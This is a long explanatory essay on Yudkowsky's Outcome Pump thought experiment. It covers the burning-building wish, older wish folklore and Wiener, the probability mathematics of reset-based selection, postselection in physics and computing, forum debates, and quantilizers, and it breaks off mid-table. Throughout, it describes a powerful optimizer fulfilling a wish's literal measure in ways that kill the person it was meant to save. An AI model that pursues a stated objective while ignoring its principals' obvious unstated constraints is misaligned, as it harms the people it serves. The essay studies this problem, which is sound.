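# The Outcome Pump: a thought experiment about wishes and their unstated constraints

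## The story of the burning building and where it came from

The Outcome Pump is an imaginary machine that makes a chosen event happen by resetting time until the event occurs. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone uses the machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and the machine gets her out by blowing the building up. The essay is about how much people leave out when they make a wish. Yudkowsky writes about artificial intelligence and co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Well over a hundred later posts and comments link to the essay, the latest from May 2026, and people still argue over what, if anything, the example proves.

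The Outcome Pump needs a time machine, so nobody is going to build one. It is useful as an example because it contains little else.

### The fire

The user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is inside. They cannot rush in after her, and nobody would hear them shout for help, but they have an Outcome Pump in a pocket. If the user connects it to a coin, sets it to heads and flips the coin, the coin comes up heads, because the device rewinds any run of events that ends in tails. The user can also give each possible outcome its own reset probability, the chance that the device rewinds it. Yudkowsky calls the rule that assigns these probabilities the future function, and this function is in effect the wish.

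So the user has to write one, in a hurry. The device does not accept English, but it has 3D scanners for the near vicinity and some built-in pattern matching. The user holds up a photograph of their mother's head and shoulders, lets the device match it, and then selects everything physically continuous with the matched part, so that the wish covers her whole body. They set the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the building's centre. Then they press Enter while shouting "Get my mother out of the building!" in case that helps.

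At first nothing happens. The user looks round for a fire engine, or a strong, fast runner who will carry their mother out. Then the gas main under the building explodes, destroying the building and throwing the mother's shattered body into the air, away from where the centre of the building used to be. The device has a button for regretting wishes, but a burning beam lands on the user before they can press it.

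The explosion scores very well on the measure the user entered, which was the mother's distance from the building. A firefighter would have left her on the pavement across the road, and the explosion moves her farther. It also meets the request the user shouted, because she is out of the building.

The user wanted their mother alive and well. They expressed this in an English sentence that mentions neither her life nor her health, then translated the sentence into a measure of distance, which does not even mention being outside. Yudkowsky says the user wanted her to go on living but wished for her to be further from a certain point. A person's *intent* is what they want from a request, including the parts they did not say. An *unstated constraint* is a condition they would insist on if asked, but did not put into the wish. Here, the obvious unstated constraint is that the mother be alive.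 The user remembered to include her legs but never thought of this condition because it was so obvious.

### The wish-drafters

Yudkowsky first published the essay on 24 November 2007, according to MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, part of a series on the forum LessWrong that revisited his old posts in order. The essay originally appeared on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he wrote before LessWrong existed.

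Yudkowsky was arguing against the Open-Source Wish Project, a collective effort to write wishes that no genie could spoil, and he opens with a long quotation from it. The project's description assumed that the genie would read every wish in the most malicious way possible and use any loophole it found, so the plan was to pool the wisdom of all humanity and close the loopholes beforehand. The quotation comes from version 1.1 of a wish for immortality. The wisher asks for a healthy and "apparently normal" version of their current body, containing their current mental state. The body must heal three sigmas (standard deviations) faster than the average given the medicine available to the wisher, and no illness may disable it for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in any year.

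The project's careful wording is appealing if the genie acts like a hostile lawyer looking for loopholes. Yudkowsky argues that the wisher is in no less trouble when the genie isn't hostile. He drafts a burning-building wish in the project's style, which begins by defining "my mother" as the woman who shares half the wisher's genes and gave birth to them, and concludes that the effort is pointless, though it does show people the wrong way to approach genies.

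The device either rewinds time or does not, according to a rule that the user wrote. The essay is therefore not about a hostile genie, though some readers have taken the quotation as a sign that it is.

### Three kinds of genies

The first line of the essay proper sorts genies into three kinds: those to whom a person can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent.

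Yudkowsky says almost nothing more about the weak genies. Wording presumably matters less with them because they can do so little and a human wisher can foresee most of what they might try. He puts the Outcome Pump among the genies for which "No wish is safe", even though it has no intelligence of the ordinary sort. It is powerful because it can reach any future that physics allows, including futures that no planner would have come up with.

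Yudkowsky explains why every wish is unsafe, not just this clumsy one, by starting with the person making it. A passer-by asked to get an old woman out of a burning building may help or pretend not to hear, but neither the passer-by nor the person asking will consider blowing up the building. People don't have to reject such terrible plans, because the plans never occur to them. The request sounds much safer than it is because the speaker checks it against only a short list of decent options.

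Yudkowsky compares the user to biologists of an earlier generation, among them Wynne-Edwards, Allee and Brereton, who expected animals to evolve restraint in breeding if selection favoured groups with small populations. When experimenters imposed that kind of selection in the laboratory, he reports, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. A cannibal that keeps numbers down by eating other animals' young leaves more descendants than an animal that doesn't breed. This is plain in hindsight, but the biologists missed it because they "only saw the solutions they would have used themselves".

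On this account, a genie is safe only if it shares all of the wisher's standards of judgment. The wish is then unnecessary, because such a genie would have fetched the mother without being asked.

This classification has no place for a powerful genie that does not share the wisher's values but is still safe for some short, sensible wishes. Yudkowsky thinks there is no such genie. Much of the later criticism amounts to the claim that there could be, and that the Outcome Pump on a gentler setting might be one.

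### A wish-granter with no mind

Yudkowsky reminds the reader more than once that the device is not sentient. A granter with a mind can go wrong in familiar ways. It may bear the wisher a grudge, or it may be too dim to follow what they said. Neither explanation is open to anyone who wants to blame the Outcome Pump. It has no grudge, and it cannot have misheard the user's sentence, because the sentence never went in. Take away malice and stupidity and the natural suspect is the wish. (There is one other suspect, which is the supply of futures that the device selects from. A machine that draws on a strange supply will turn out strange results whatever anybody asks of it.)

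An *optimizer* is any process, with or without a mind, that steers events towards outcomes that score high on some measure. A chess program is an optimizer whose measure is winning. Natural selection is another optimizer, which is why the essay includes the cannibals. The Outcome Pump, which is just a measure and a rewind mechanism, is about as simple an optimizer as anyone could describe.

It also helps to separate a system's *beliefs*, meaning what it predicts about the world, from its *preferences*, meaning what it steers the world towards. A system can have true beliefs about someone's preferences without sharing them. A burglar may know exactly how much the owner wants to keep the silver, and use that knowledge only to guess where it is. The Outcome Pump is unusual because its future function acts as a preference, but it has no beliefs at all. It does not predict that the gas main will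 explode or that the user will be horrified, so the question of whether it understands what the user wants does not arise.

### Older wishes

The obvious ancestor is W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story from a 1902 collection. A sergeant-major back from India shows the White family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. Mr. White wishes for two hundred pounds. Soon a man from the factory where his son works comes to tell the family that machinery has killed the son. The company admits no responsibility but offers them two hundred pounds. The parents wish their son back, something knocks at the door in the dark, and they use the last wish to send it away.

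Jacobs's story closely resembles the Outcome Pump. The money arrives through an industrial accident and a routine payment, with no visible magic, much as the mother leaves the building through a gas explosion. But Jacobs supplies a motive. A holy man put the spell on the paw to show that fate rules people's lives and that those who interfere with it do so to their sorrow. Even a very carefully worded wish probably would not have helped Mr. White, because the paw exists to teach people like him that lesson. The Open-Source Wish Project was preparing for this sort of granter.

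Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), read the story differently. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*, he retold it beside the tale of the fisherman and the genie and that of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until it nearly drowns him. He thought all these tales assume that magic follows instructions literally. This doesn't quite fit them. The fisherman's genie is hostile and has vowed to kill whoever frees him, and Wiener passes quickly over the holy man. He wanted the part of the folklore that would also apply to machines, which do not hold grudges.

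Wiener's own examples are drier. In one, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, someone trains a machine on a war game whose rules for victory do not match what the country actually wants, and the machine finds a policy that wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

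Wiener returned to the subject in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). He writes that magic gives "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expects learning machines to do the same. Yudkowsky's safe wish, written more than forty years later, uses "should" in a very similar way. His essay does not mention Wiener. But a LessWrong member who posted extracts in 2013, under the title *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, found a strong overlap with the forum's discussions of AI risk.

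Wiener also makes a point about timing in the book that is missing from the folktales. People usually get what they want by using feedback. They take a step, compare the result with what they expected, and turn back if it looks wrong. Wiener saw far more danger in a machine that nobody can inspect until it reaches the final goal. He says he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could grab if the car headed for a tree. He thought fail-safe devices were fine against a danger that engineers already understand, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognised. The Outcome Pump is close to the worst case by this standard, because the user sees only the course of events that the device keeps, and by the time it looks wrong it is nearly over.

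Unlike Wiener's machines, Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump takes no instructions in words. "Literal-minded" therefore describes it poorly, since the term suggests a servant who follows the exact words of an order. The gap in the burning-building story is between what the user wanted and a quantity that the scanners could measure.

Writers still use the folklore. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) cites King Midas, the apprentice's broom, the Golem of Prague and Tithonus, who got immortality without eternal youth, before claiming that genies are now an engineering problem. Its genie must obey and doesn't care whether the wish was wise, which is much closer to Wiener than to Jacobs. Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023) is an animated version of the burning building story, made with Yudkowsky's approval.

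### What is in dispute

The story goes by quickly, and a reader who nods along may end up agreeing to several different things.

The disaster may not follow from the mechanism Yudkowsky describes. Gas mains rarely explode and firefighters often turn up, so a device that only rewinds some futures and keeps others might well have settled on a rescue by a firefighter. Whether it would depends on how the reset probabilities work and on what was likely to happen anyway.

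If the outcome does follow from the wish, the story may show only that distance was a poor thing to measure and that the user needs a better measure. Or it may show that every short goal has a similar loophole. Yudkowsky goes further than either and concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains everything the wisher cares about.

In a note added above the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that his argument was about what it takes to make a system *want* the right thing. He rejects a different reading, which many readers have held, that the point is the Outcome Pump's lack of access to what the user meant. quinesie, introducing themselves on LessWrong, took the lesson to be that the device cannot understand what a person really wants, and that a badly designed AI would fail in an analogous way. On that reading, a machine that does understand people would seem to avoid the problem.

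## How the device selects a future

The Outcome Pump works by rejecting futures, so the future the user ends up seeing depends on the reset probabilities and the *base distribution*. The user supplies the reset probabilities. The base distribution is how likely each course of events would be with the device switched off.

### The reweighting rule

Call a complete course of events a history, h. Write P(h) for its base probability and r(h) for its reset probability. In any single run, the chance that h happens and the device keeps it is P(h) × (1 − r(h)). If the device rewinds instead, the next run starts from the same point with the same chances, so the odds between histories don't drift however many runs it takes. The user only ever sees a run that the device kept. To find how likely each history is among the kept runs, divide its chance by the total for all histories:

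new probability of h = P(h)(1 − r(h)) ÷ [the sum of P(h′)(1 − r(h′)) over every history h′]

In Yudkowsky's coin example, the user sets a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails. A fair coin then has a 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 chance of landing heads without a reset, and a 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 chance of landing tails without one. The odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails, matching the figure in the essay.

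A history that was impossible beforehand has P(h) = 0 and stays at zero, so the device cannot grant a wish by breaking the laws of physics. Two histories with the same reset probability keep their original odds relative to each other, however strange one of them is. If every reset probability is either 0 or 1, the rule reduces to *conditioning*, which means keeping the histories that meet a condition, dropping the rest, and rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one.

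### Ten dollars or a hundred

The essay's other numerical example is a mysterious machine that spits out money. The user wants as much as possible but doesn't know the most it can pay, so they set reset probabilities that fall as the sum rises, with 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. Yudkowsky says the result "tends to be as high as possible in the future function".

With these numbers, the device favors the larger payout only weakly. It keeps a $10 payout once in a hundred million runs and a $100 payout once in ten million. Only the ratio of these chances matters, and it is 10 to 1 in favor of $100. If the machine was already more than ten times as likely to pay $10 as $100, $10 is still the more likely result.

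Suppose the machine pays $10 in 99% of cases and $100 in the other 1%. Without the device, the average payout is $10.90. With it, the chance of $100 rises from 1% to about 9%, and the average rises to about $18. A device that maximized the payout would produce $100 every time.

The Outcome Pump reweights the possible futures, and it behaves more like a maximizer when the user enters a steeper future function. If the device kept $100 a million times as readily as $10, the odds on the same machine would be about 10,000 to 1 in favor of the larger sum. The essay gives no numbers for the fire example, and whether an explosion would be more likely than an ordinary rescue depends on the steepness of the function and on the base distribution.

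The very high reset probabilities in the money example leave room to favor larger payouts. The chance of keeping an outcome cannot exceed 1, so a user who doesn't know the maximum payout has to start with low chances. If the pattern continues, with ten times the money always ten times as likely to be kept, the device can distinguish payouts up to a billion dollars. However, such low chances lead to many resets. On the 99-to-1 machine above, the device would go through about 92 million runs on average before it kept one.

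### Futures that never happen

According to the essay, the ninety-two million discarded runs don't kill any versions of the user, because physicists say that any future containing a reset is inconsistent and so never happens.

Yudkowsky returned to the difference between these two pictures in *Causal Universes* (2012). The first kind of time machine changes history. A computer could simulate it by saving a copy of the universe every nanosecond and reloading an old copy whenever someone travels back. Reloading erases everything that happened after that copy was saved, which Yudkowsky counts as ending that world and killing everyone in it. On that view, using this kind of Outcome Pump to control a coin flip would be appalling, because each reset would kill everyone.

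In the second kind, history never changes, because it already includes whatever the time traveller does. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. He takes a four-by-four grid and adds a loop, so that one cell's state on the second tick comes from its state on the third. A computer can't work out the ticks in order, because the second and third depend on each other, but it can list every conceivable history and discard those that break a rule. Sixteen cells over three ticks make 48 bits, or about 281 trillion candidates, which Yudkowsky considers quite practical to search.

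The Outcome Pump of the essay belongs to this second kind. Its law is that no reset occurs, so histories containing a reset are excluded, and nobody has to live through them. The law can also accommodate partial reset probabilities if the device makes a random draw. For the coin with a 99% chance of a reset on heads, the device could roll a hundred-sided die alongside the flip and reset on heads unless the die shows one particular face. After every combination of coin and die that would trigger a reset is excluded, the rest have exactly the weights in the formula.

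Consistency alone does not determine how likely each history is. In the Game of Life example, the looping cell can be alive or dead. Both histories are consistent, and the rules don't make either more likely. The Outcome Pump needs the further assumption that the surviving histories keep their relative probabilities when the others are eliminated.

The two pictures also differ on when the selection starts. A machine that reloads a saved copy can only alter what comes after the save, while a filter on whole histories can also affect earlier events. One commenter on the essay pointed out that, under such a filter, the firefighters might have set out five minutes before the user made the wish, because somebody saw smoke. The commenter thought it more realistic that nobody would ever have discovered the device, since a history containing it would have to include every improbable outcome people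 ever use it to produce, which makes that history itself improbable. The essay's own examples seem closer to the reloading machine, because the user sets the device before flipping the coin, and the selection works on the flip.

### Time loops in the laboratory

Physicists have a theory of time travel that uses nearly the same rule. In theory, general relativity allows closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that lead back into their own past. *Closed timelike curves via post-selection* (Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues, 2010) models such a loop with *postselection*, which means keeping only the runs of an experiment that end in a chosen result.

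Their loop begins with two quantum systems in an entangled state, meaning that the results of measurements on them are correlated, and it ends by requiring two systems to be in that same state. The model scales any nonzero chance of this ending up to certainty, but if quantum mechanics gives it no chance, the event cannot happen. This enforces what physicists call the Novikov principle, that only self-consistent sequences of events occur. Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues (2010), in *The quantum mechanics of time travel through post-selected teleportation*, add that anything that happens in such a loop can also happen in ordinary quantum mechanics with some probability. The Outcome Pump has the same property because rescaling probabilities cannot make an impossible outcome possible.

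The group tested the model on the grandfather paradox, using single photons. Each photon carried two quantum bits. Its polarization represented the traveller going forward in time, and its path represented the traveller going back. A rotatable plate served as a "quantum gun" that could flip the polarization, which meant the photon had "killed" its earlier self. The experimenters could set the gun anywhere from always missing to always hitting. Two more quantum bits recorded the polarization before and after the shot. The experimenters then kept only the photons that met the loop's closing condition.

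Among the photons the experimenters kept, the two records disagreed with a probability of 0.01 ± 0.04, which is consistent with the gun never hitting. As they made the gun more accurate, fewer photons passed the selection, and those that passed were ones the gun had missed.

The experimenters sorted their data to make the kind of selection that the Outcome Pump makes by rewinding time. No photon travelled back in time, and ordinary quantum mechanics already predicts what the sorted data should look like. The result therefore confirms the statistics of selection, but it can't show that a real time loop would obey them. According to the paper, nobody has ever observed such a loop.

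In the physicist David Deutsch's rival account of closed timelike curves, the time traveller does kill her grandfather. An even mixture of "alive" and "dead" enters the loop and the same mixture comes out, but whoever goes in alive comes out dead, and vice versa. Lloyd and colleagues prefer their own theory but concede that the choice between the two may have to wait for a full theory of quantum gravity. The Outcome Pump's rule is therefore a stipulation, though physicists have independently formulated the same rule.

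### What a computer could do with it

Computer scientists study postselection without assuming a time machine, to explore what a computer could do if it were always lucky. *Continuous-Variable Instantaneous Quantum Computing is hard to sample* (2016) describes postselection as permission to abort a computation and restart it without penalty whenever the result is unsatisfactory. That description also fits the Outcome Pump.

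In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time*, Aaronson begins with the problem of finding values that make a logical formula with many variables true. With postselection, one can set every variable at random and discard all the runs in which the formula is false. If a solution exists, this leaves a run that found one. Without postselection, this method would take about 10^30 attempts for a formula with a hundred variables and a single solution.

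Aaronson's main result is a proof that a quantum computer with postselection could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a class called PP. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of the possible settings of a formula's variables make it true. Researchers believe this is much harder than finding one setting that works. An ordinary computer with postselection probably could not solve all of these problems efficiently. If it could, according to *Computation in generalised probabilistic theories* (2014), a tower of complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct would collapse to its third level.

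Aaronson also describes "anthropic computing", in which people arrange to exist only where a computer has produced the desired output. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay connected this idea to the Outcome Pump, and thought that the argument against trusting the pump applied unchanged to anthropic computing.

*Classical simulation of commuting quantum computations implies collapse of the polynomial hierarchy* (2010) calls postselection mainly a theoretical tool, because doing it by repetition may take exponentially many runs. A result with probability p in each run takes 1/p runs on average to appear. The time machine in the Outcome Pump only removes this wait. Without it, a person could still select heads by flipping a coin repeatedly and discarding the tails.

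### Measuring a wish in bits

This kind of selection is usually measured in bits. A wish with probability p per run takes log2(1/p) bits, the number of times the possibilities must be halved to leave only those that satisfy the wish. Getting heads on a fair coin takes one bit, getting ten heads in a row takes ten, and a one-in-a-billion event takes about thirty.

The number of bits of selection a wish requires doesn't depend on the wish's length. "A thousand heads in a row" is a short request that takes a thousand bits, while a page of detailed instructions might need hardly any if things were going to turn out that way anyway.

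For graded wishes, the measure is relative entropy, the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome has become, averaged over the new probabilities. The coin with 99-to-1 odds comes to 0.92 bits, slightly less than a guaranteed result. The money machine that usually pays $10 comes to only 0.18 bits, despite its 92 million runs. Guaranteeing the $100 would take 6.6 bits.

### When the device breaks first

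In the essay, the device has one limit. If the user asks for something too unlikely, the time machine suffers "a spontaneous mechanical failure" before the outcome occurs.

The formula explains why. A broken device rewinds nothing, so a run in which it breaks is allowed to stand whatever else happened in it. Suppose the wish has a chance p of coming true in each run and the device has a chance f of breaking. The runs that stand are those in which the wish came true and those in which the device broke, and the wish's share of them is about p/(p + f). With a device that breaks once in a million runs, the chances look like this:

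| Chance of the wish in one run | Bits of selection | Chance that the user gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 0.1% |

In the last row, a fault that should almost never occur has become almost certain because it was a thousand times more likely than the wish. Similarly, a perfect gun in the photon experiment would leave no photons to keep, so the selection picks out whatever small inaccuracy the gun has. Aaronson notes the same effect in computing, where postselection can magnify any nonzero chance of error in an earlier calculation without limit.

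Here p is the chance that the device keeps a run, which makes the money example look rather reckless. With those settings, the device keeps about one run in 92 million. If it breaks once in a million runs, then about 99 times in 100 it will break before it keeps a run, and the user will get whatever the machine would have paid anyway.

Another commenter under the essay wondered whether the failure rate stays the same from one reset to the next. It should, if a reset also undoes the wear on the device. The commenter then suggested running pumps in groups of three, with the failure of any one causing the others to reset. If the breakdowns are independent, all three fail together once in 10^18 runs, so a one-in-a-billion wish is safe from such a failure. The limit is then set by anything that could destroy all three at once. If such an event has a chance of one in a hundred million per run,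 it will happen ten times for every wish granted. The commenter asked whether ten pumps around the world, each guarding the others, would "invite a planet killer astronomical threat". By the formula, they might if the wish were unlikely enough.

Another commenter proposed making the device fail more often, by adding a random source that sometimes stops it, to limit the improbability it can cause. If the source stops the device in one run in a thousand, no event, wanted or unwanted, can become more than a thousand times likelier. In general, if the source stops the device in a fraction f of runs, the limit is 1/f. The user can no longer rely on the device for the most improbable wishes, since at a failure rate of one in a thousand, a one-in-a-billion wish succeeds only about once in a million attempts. But the user gets a known bound on how far the device can distort the world.

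### Thiotimoline

In the same comments, someone half-remembered a story about a chemical that had to get wet. A person could use it to rescue their mother by pouring water on it only if she got out, at some risk that a hurricane would form and soak it instead. Another reader identified the source as Isaac Asimov's stories about thiotimoline, an imaginary compound so soluble that it dissolves just before water reaches it. Asimov introduced thiotimoline in a 1948 spoof of a scientific paper.

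The hurricanes come from "Thiotimoline and the Space Age" (Analog, October 1960), which is written as a speech to a society of chemists. Researchers have linked thousands of thiotimoline samples so that the last dissolves up to a day before anyone wets the first. Some try to cheat by waiting for the last sample to dissolve and then withholding water from the first, but an accident wets it every time. Several attempts coincide with hurricanes Carol, Edna and Diane, real storms that struck New England in the 1950s.

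The commenter was right about the weather but added the rescue. Asimov's speaker is more interested in learning beforehand whether a satellite launch will succeed, and in causing hurricanes as a weapon.

In terms of the Outcome Pump, the condition is that the sample gets wet, and histories in which it stays dry are ruled out. Normally, the most likely way to meet the condition is for someone to wet the sample with water from a beaker. Locking the sample in a strong safe removes the easy ways and leaves events such as floods. The commenter noticed a flaw in this, which is the same problem as the firefighters who set out early. If the selection reaches back far enough, the most likely way for the sample to get wet is that nobody locks it in the safe.

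## Why the building explodes, and when it would not

Yudkowsky gives no probabilities for the fire, so working out when the Outcome Pump would blow up the building requires inventing some.

### Four endings

Suppose the fire can end in four ways. (The numbers here are made up.) Without the device, a fire crew brings the mother out in 1 case in 100 and leaves her 20 metres from the building's centre. In 1 case in 1,000 she falls from a window and dies 10 metres from the centre. In 1 case in 1,000,000 the gas main explodes and throws her 100 metres. Otherwise she stays inside, which counts as a distance of zero.

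If the wish is simply that she be outside the building, the device rewinds every run in which she is still inside and keeps all the others. The chances of the three remaining endings add up to 0.011001. Dividing each by this total gives about 91% for the crew, 9% for the fall and 0.009% for the explosion. The risk of a fatal fall is still serious, but the building almost certainly stays up.

The user in the essay asked for distance instead. Suppose the device keeps a run with probability 10^(d/10 − 10), where d is the mother's distance in metres, so every extra 10 metres makes it ten times likelier to keep the run. It then keeps one in ten billion of the runs in which she stays inside, one in a billion of the falls, one in a hundred million of the rescues, and every explosion. Multiplying these rates by the base chances gives the rescue a weight of 10^-10 and the explosion a weight of 10^-6,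 which is about 99.98% of the total across all outcomes.

If the wish is again the plain one, but the fire is somewhere no crew can reach, so that the chance of a rescue is 1 in 10 million, she almost certainly falls.

| Ending | Base chance | Plain wish | Distance wish | Plain wish, no crew in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays inside | about 99% | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Fatal fall | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.0001% | 99.9% |
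| Rescue | 1 in 100 (1 in 10 million with no crew) | 91% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Explosion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 99.98% | 0.1% |

The plain wish can also blow up the building. If there is no crew and bars on the windows reduce the chance of a fall to one in a billion, an explosion is the most likely remaining way out, and its probability under the wish is about 91%.

With these numbers, making the distance wish less steep would not make a rescue by the crew likely. If the device becomes ten times likelier to keep a run for every 20 metres instead of every 10, the explosion and the rescue each have a chance of about 8%, and in most of the remaining cases the mother is still in the building. With a gentler slope than that she usually stays inside, and with a steeper one she is usually blown up. No slope gives the rescue more than about a 9% chance, compared with 91% under the plain wish.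 The explosion leaves her 80 metres farther away than the rescue does, while the rescue leaves her only 20 metres farther away than staying inside, so any slope steep enough to get her out of the building favours the explosion far more strongly than the rescue.

Yudkowsky says that a nuclear weapon would increase the distance even more, and that a more powerful genie could fling her out of the Solar System. The formula partly supports this. If the user extended the tenfold rule to a kilometre, an event that threw her that far would be a more likely outcome than the gas main explosion as long as its base chance was above 10^-96. Almost anything physically possible might qualify, though the device would break down long before it produced an event that unlikely.

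### A ceiling on disaster

For a wish that the device either grants or doesn't, there is a simple limit on how much likelier it can make any particular disaster. The chance of something bad, given that the wish came true, is

P(bad | wish) = P(bad and wish) ÷ P(wish)

The chance that both happen cannot be larger than the chance that the bad thing happens, so

P(bad | wish) ≤ P(bad) ÷ P(wish)

The plain wish would have come true anyway one time in 91, so it can make a disaster at most 91 times likelier. For the distance wish, the overall share of runs that the device keeps takes the place of P(wish) in calculating this limit. That share is about one in a million, so the distance wish can make a disaster at most about a million times likelier. The explosion, which started with a probability of one in a million, becomes nearly that much likelier.

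A user who wishes only for things that already had a fair chance of happening cannot do much damage with an Outcome Pump. This is useful to anyone who wants to defend wishing, because it requires no list of what might go wrong and no theory of what the wisher values.

The word "anyway" matters because the limit concerns how much worse things can get. If the usual way of getting what the user asked for is horrible, the user will get it that way, as with the falls in the no-crew fire. P(bad) also has to be the combined probability of every disaster. A user who has thought of one explosion with a one-in-a-million chance may have missed a thousand other disasters that are equally rare. Together, those would be as likely as the fall.

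The user also has no way to find out how improbable the wish was. Someone who flips a coin until it lands heads ten times in a row knows how long it took and could have given up. An Outcome Pump discards the failed runs along with everyone's memory of them, so a wish that took a million runs feels the same as one that took two.

### Whose probabilities?

One commenter under the essay used this kind of reasoning to argue that Yudkowsky was simply wrong. Firefighters rescue people far more often than buildings explode and hurl people out, the commenter argued, so the device would blow up the building only if the future function strongly favoured that. Even a 99% reset probability would not be enough. (It makes the explosion at most a hundred times likelier, which in the invented example takes it from one in a million to one in ten thousand.)

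The commenter contrasted two versions of the wish. In the dangerous version, the device keeps any run in which the mother is more than 100 metres away after five seconds, and rewinds the rest with a probability of 99.9999%. No firefighter can carry anybody 100 metres in five seconds, so the deadline rules out every ordinary rescue. If the explosion throws her just far enough, it has about a 50% chance under the invented numbers. The milder version allows twenty minutes and sets the reset probability at 99.9%. If a crew would have taken her 100 metres away by then, the rescue again has about a 91% chance. The commenter concluded that only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe, and that the essay's "No wish is safe" is therefore false.

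The first commenter to reply objected that the essay never specifies how the device chooses an outcome. It might move as little matter as possible, or use as little energy as possible, and the quotation from the Open-Source Wish Project suggested a genie trying to subvert the wish. Others answered that the essay does specify this, since the device reruns events until the condition holds, which leaves no room for malice. The first commenter reread the passage, agreed, and raised a better objection.

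The better objection concerns where the differences between runs come from. If physics were deterministic, a rewound run would play out as before, and the device could never produce a different outcome. So the variation presumably comes from quantum events, and the base distribution is the distribution of outcomes those events produce in the few minutes after the user presses Enter. It may not match the user's expectations. The replier's best guess was that the device would do roughly what moves particles the least distance needed to satisfy the wish. A little extra heat in the right place might set off a chain reaction in the gas, while getting the fire brigade to arrive five minutes earlier would take a far less likely coincidence.

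Nobody in the thread was sure what the least improbable route is. One participant thought that small disturbances would more easily corrupt the device's sensors, which is a different way for a wish to fail, or change the firefighters' minds or make the mother jump, because brains are highly sensitive. The replier thought that brains are too redundant for that. Somebody else noted that neurons are very small compared with a hole in a gas pipe, and that nobody can control where the gas goes once it leaks. They would have accepted the explosion more readily if the basement had been full of TNT. The replier admitted that they didn't trust their own reasoning about events this improbable.

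Another commenter described a version of the device that needs no time travel. It consists of good sensors, a program that checks whether the wish has come true, a source of quantum noise, and a bomb. If the wish has not come true, the bomb triggers vacuum decay, which spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result happens in some branch, the user survives only in branches where the wish was granted. The commenter also guessed that exploding a burning building with a gas supply would take much less quantum luck than passing the mother through a wall, but thought that firefighters might be fairly easy to steer if any were close enough.

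That last condition matters more than the physics of neurons. The user's estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of rescue describes a hundred fires like this one. Perhaps in one of them a crew is already turning into the street, and in the other ninety-nine there is no crew for miles. But the device works on a single fire. If it keeps reloading the same moment, no crew ever arrives in those ninety-nine fires, and the plain wish ends with the mother falling from a window. Over all hundred fires she is rescued about 1% of the time, the same as without an Outcome Pump. The 91% holds only if the arrival of a crew is still undecided when the selection begins, or if the device filters whole histories, reaching back to when somebody might have smelled smoke.

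The essay supports both sides of this question. One commenter noticed that it suggests a powerful enough Outcome Pump might make aliens turn up by coincidence. Aliens who arrive at the right moment must have set out long before the user pressed Enter, so jostling particles after that point could not have sent them. The commenter concluded that the device is best read as magic that samples from what the user should expect, given the evidence. On that reading, the objection from physics no longer applies, and rescue by firefighters is again a possible outcome.

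A participant who had been arguing for the firefighters then asked whether all this undermines the story. If a machine samples from a bizarre, inhuman distribution and gets bizarre results, perhaps the fault is in the machine, not the wish. The reply was that physics is itself a bizarre, inhuman distribution, as are many others that someone might sample from.

The invented example suggests that the question has no general answer. With the same base distribution, replacing the distance wish with the plain wish saves the mother in most cases, but removing the fire crew kills her even if the wish stays the same. A wish is therefore dangerous relative to a particular base distribution, and "get her out of the building" is a good wish on a street with a fire station. I don't think this supports the strong form of Yudkowsky's claim, that no wish is safe. A weaker version is still uncomfortable,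 because the user can't inspect the distribution and people are most likely to use an Outcome Pump when they have run out of ordinary ways to get what they want.

### Choosing from the top one per cent

The commenter who defended the firefighters thought the essay went wrong because it was written before anyone knew about quantilizers. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed them as a safer design for AI systems. A *quantilizer* takes a base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 1% when q is 0.01. According to MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, the base distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

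A quantilizer is an Outcome Pump whose wish is that the action be in the top fraction q. By definition, that wish has a base probability of q, so the ceiling from earlier applies with P(wish) = q, and no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. The expected harm, however harm is defined, is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one human plan in a million would blow up the building, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan at most once in ten thousand times, even if nobody has specified that explosions are bad.

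In the fire example, we can treat the four endings as actions and rank them by distance from the building, keeping the measure that did so badly before.

| Fraction q | Explosion | Rescue | Fatal fall | Stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.001% | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

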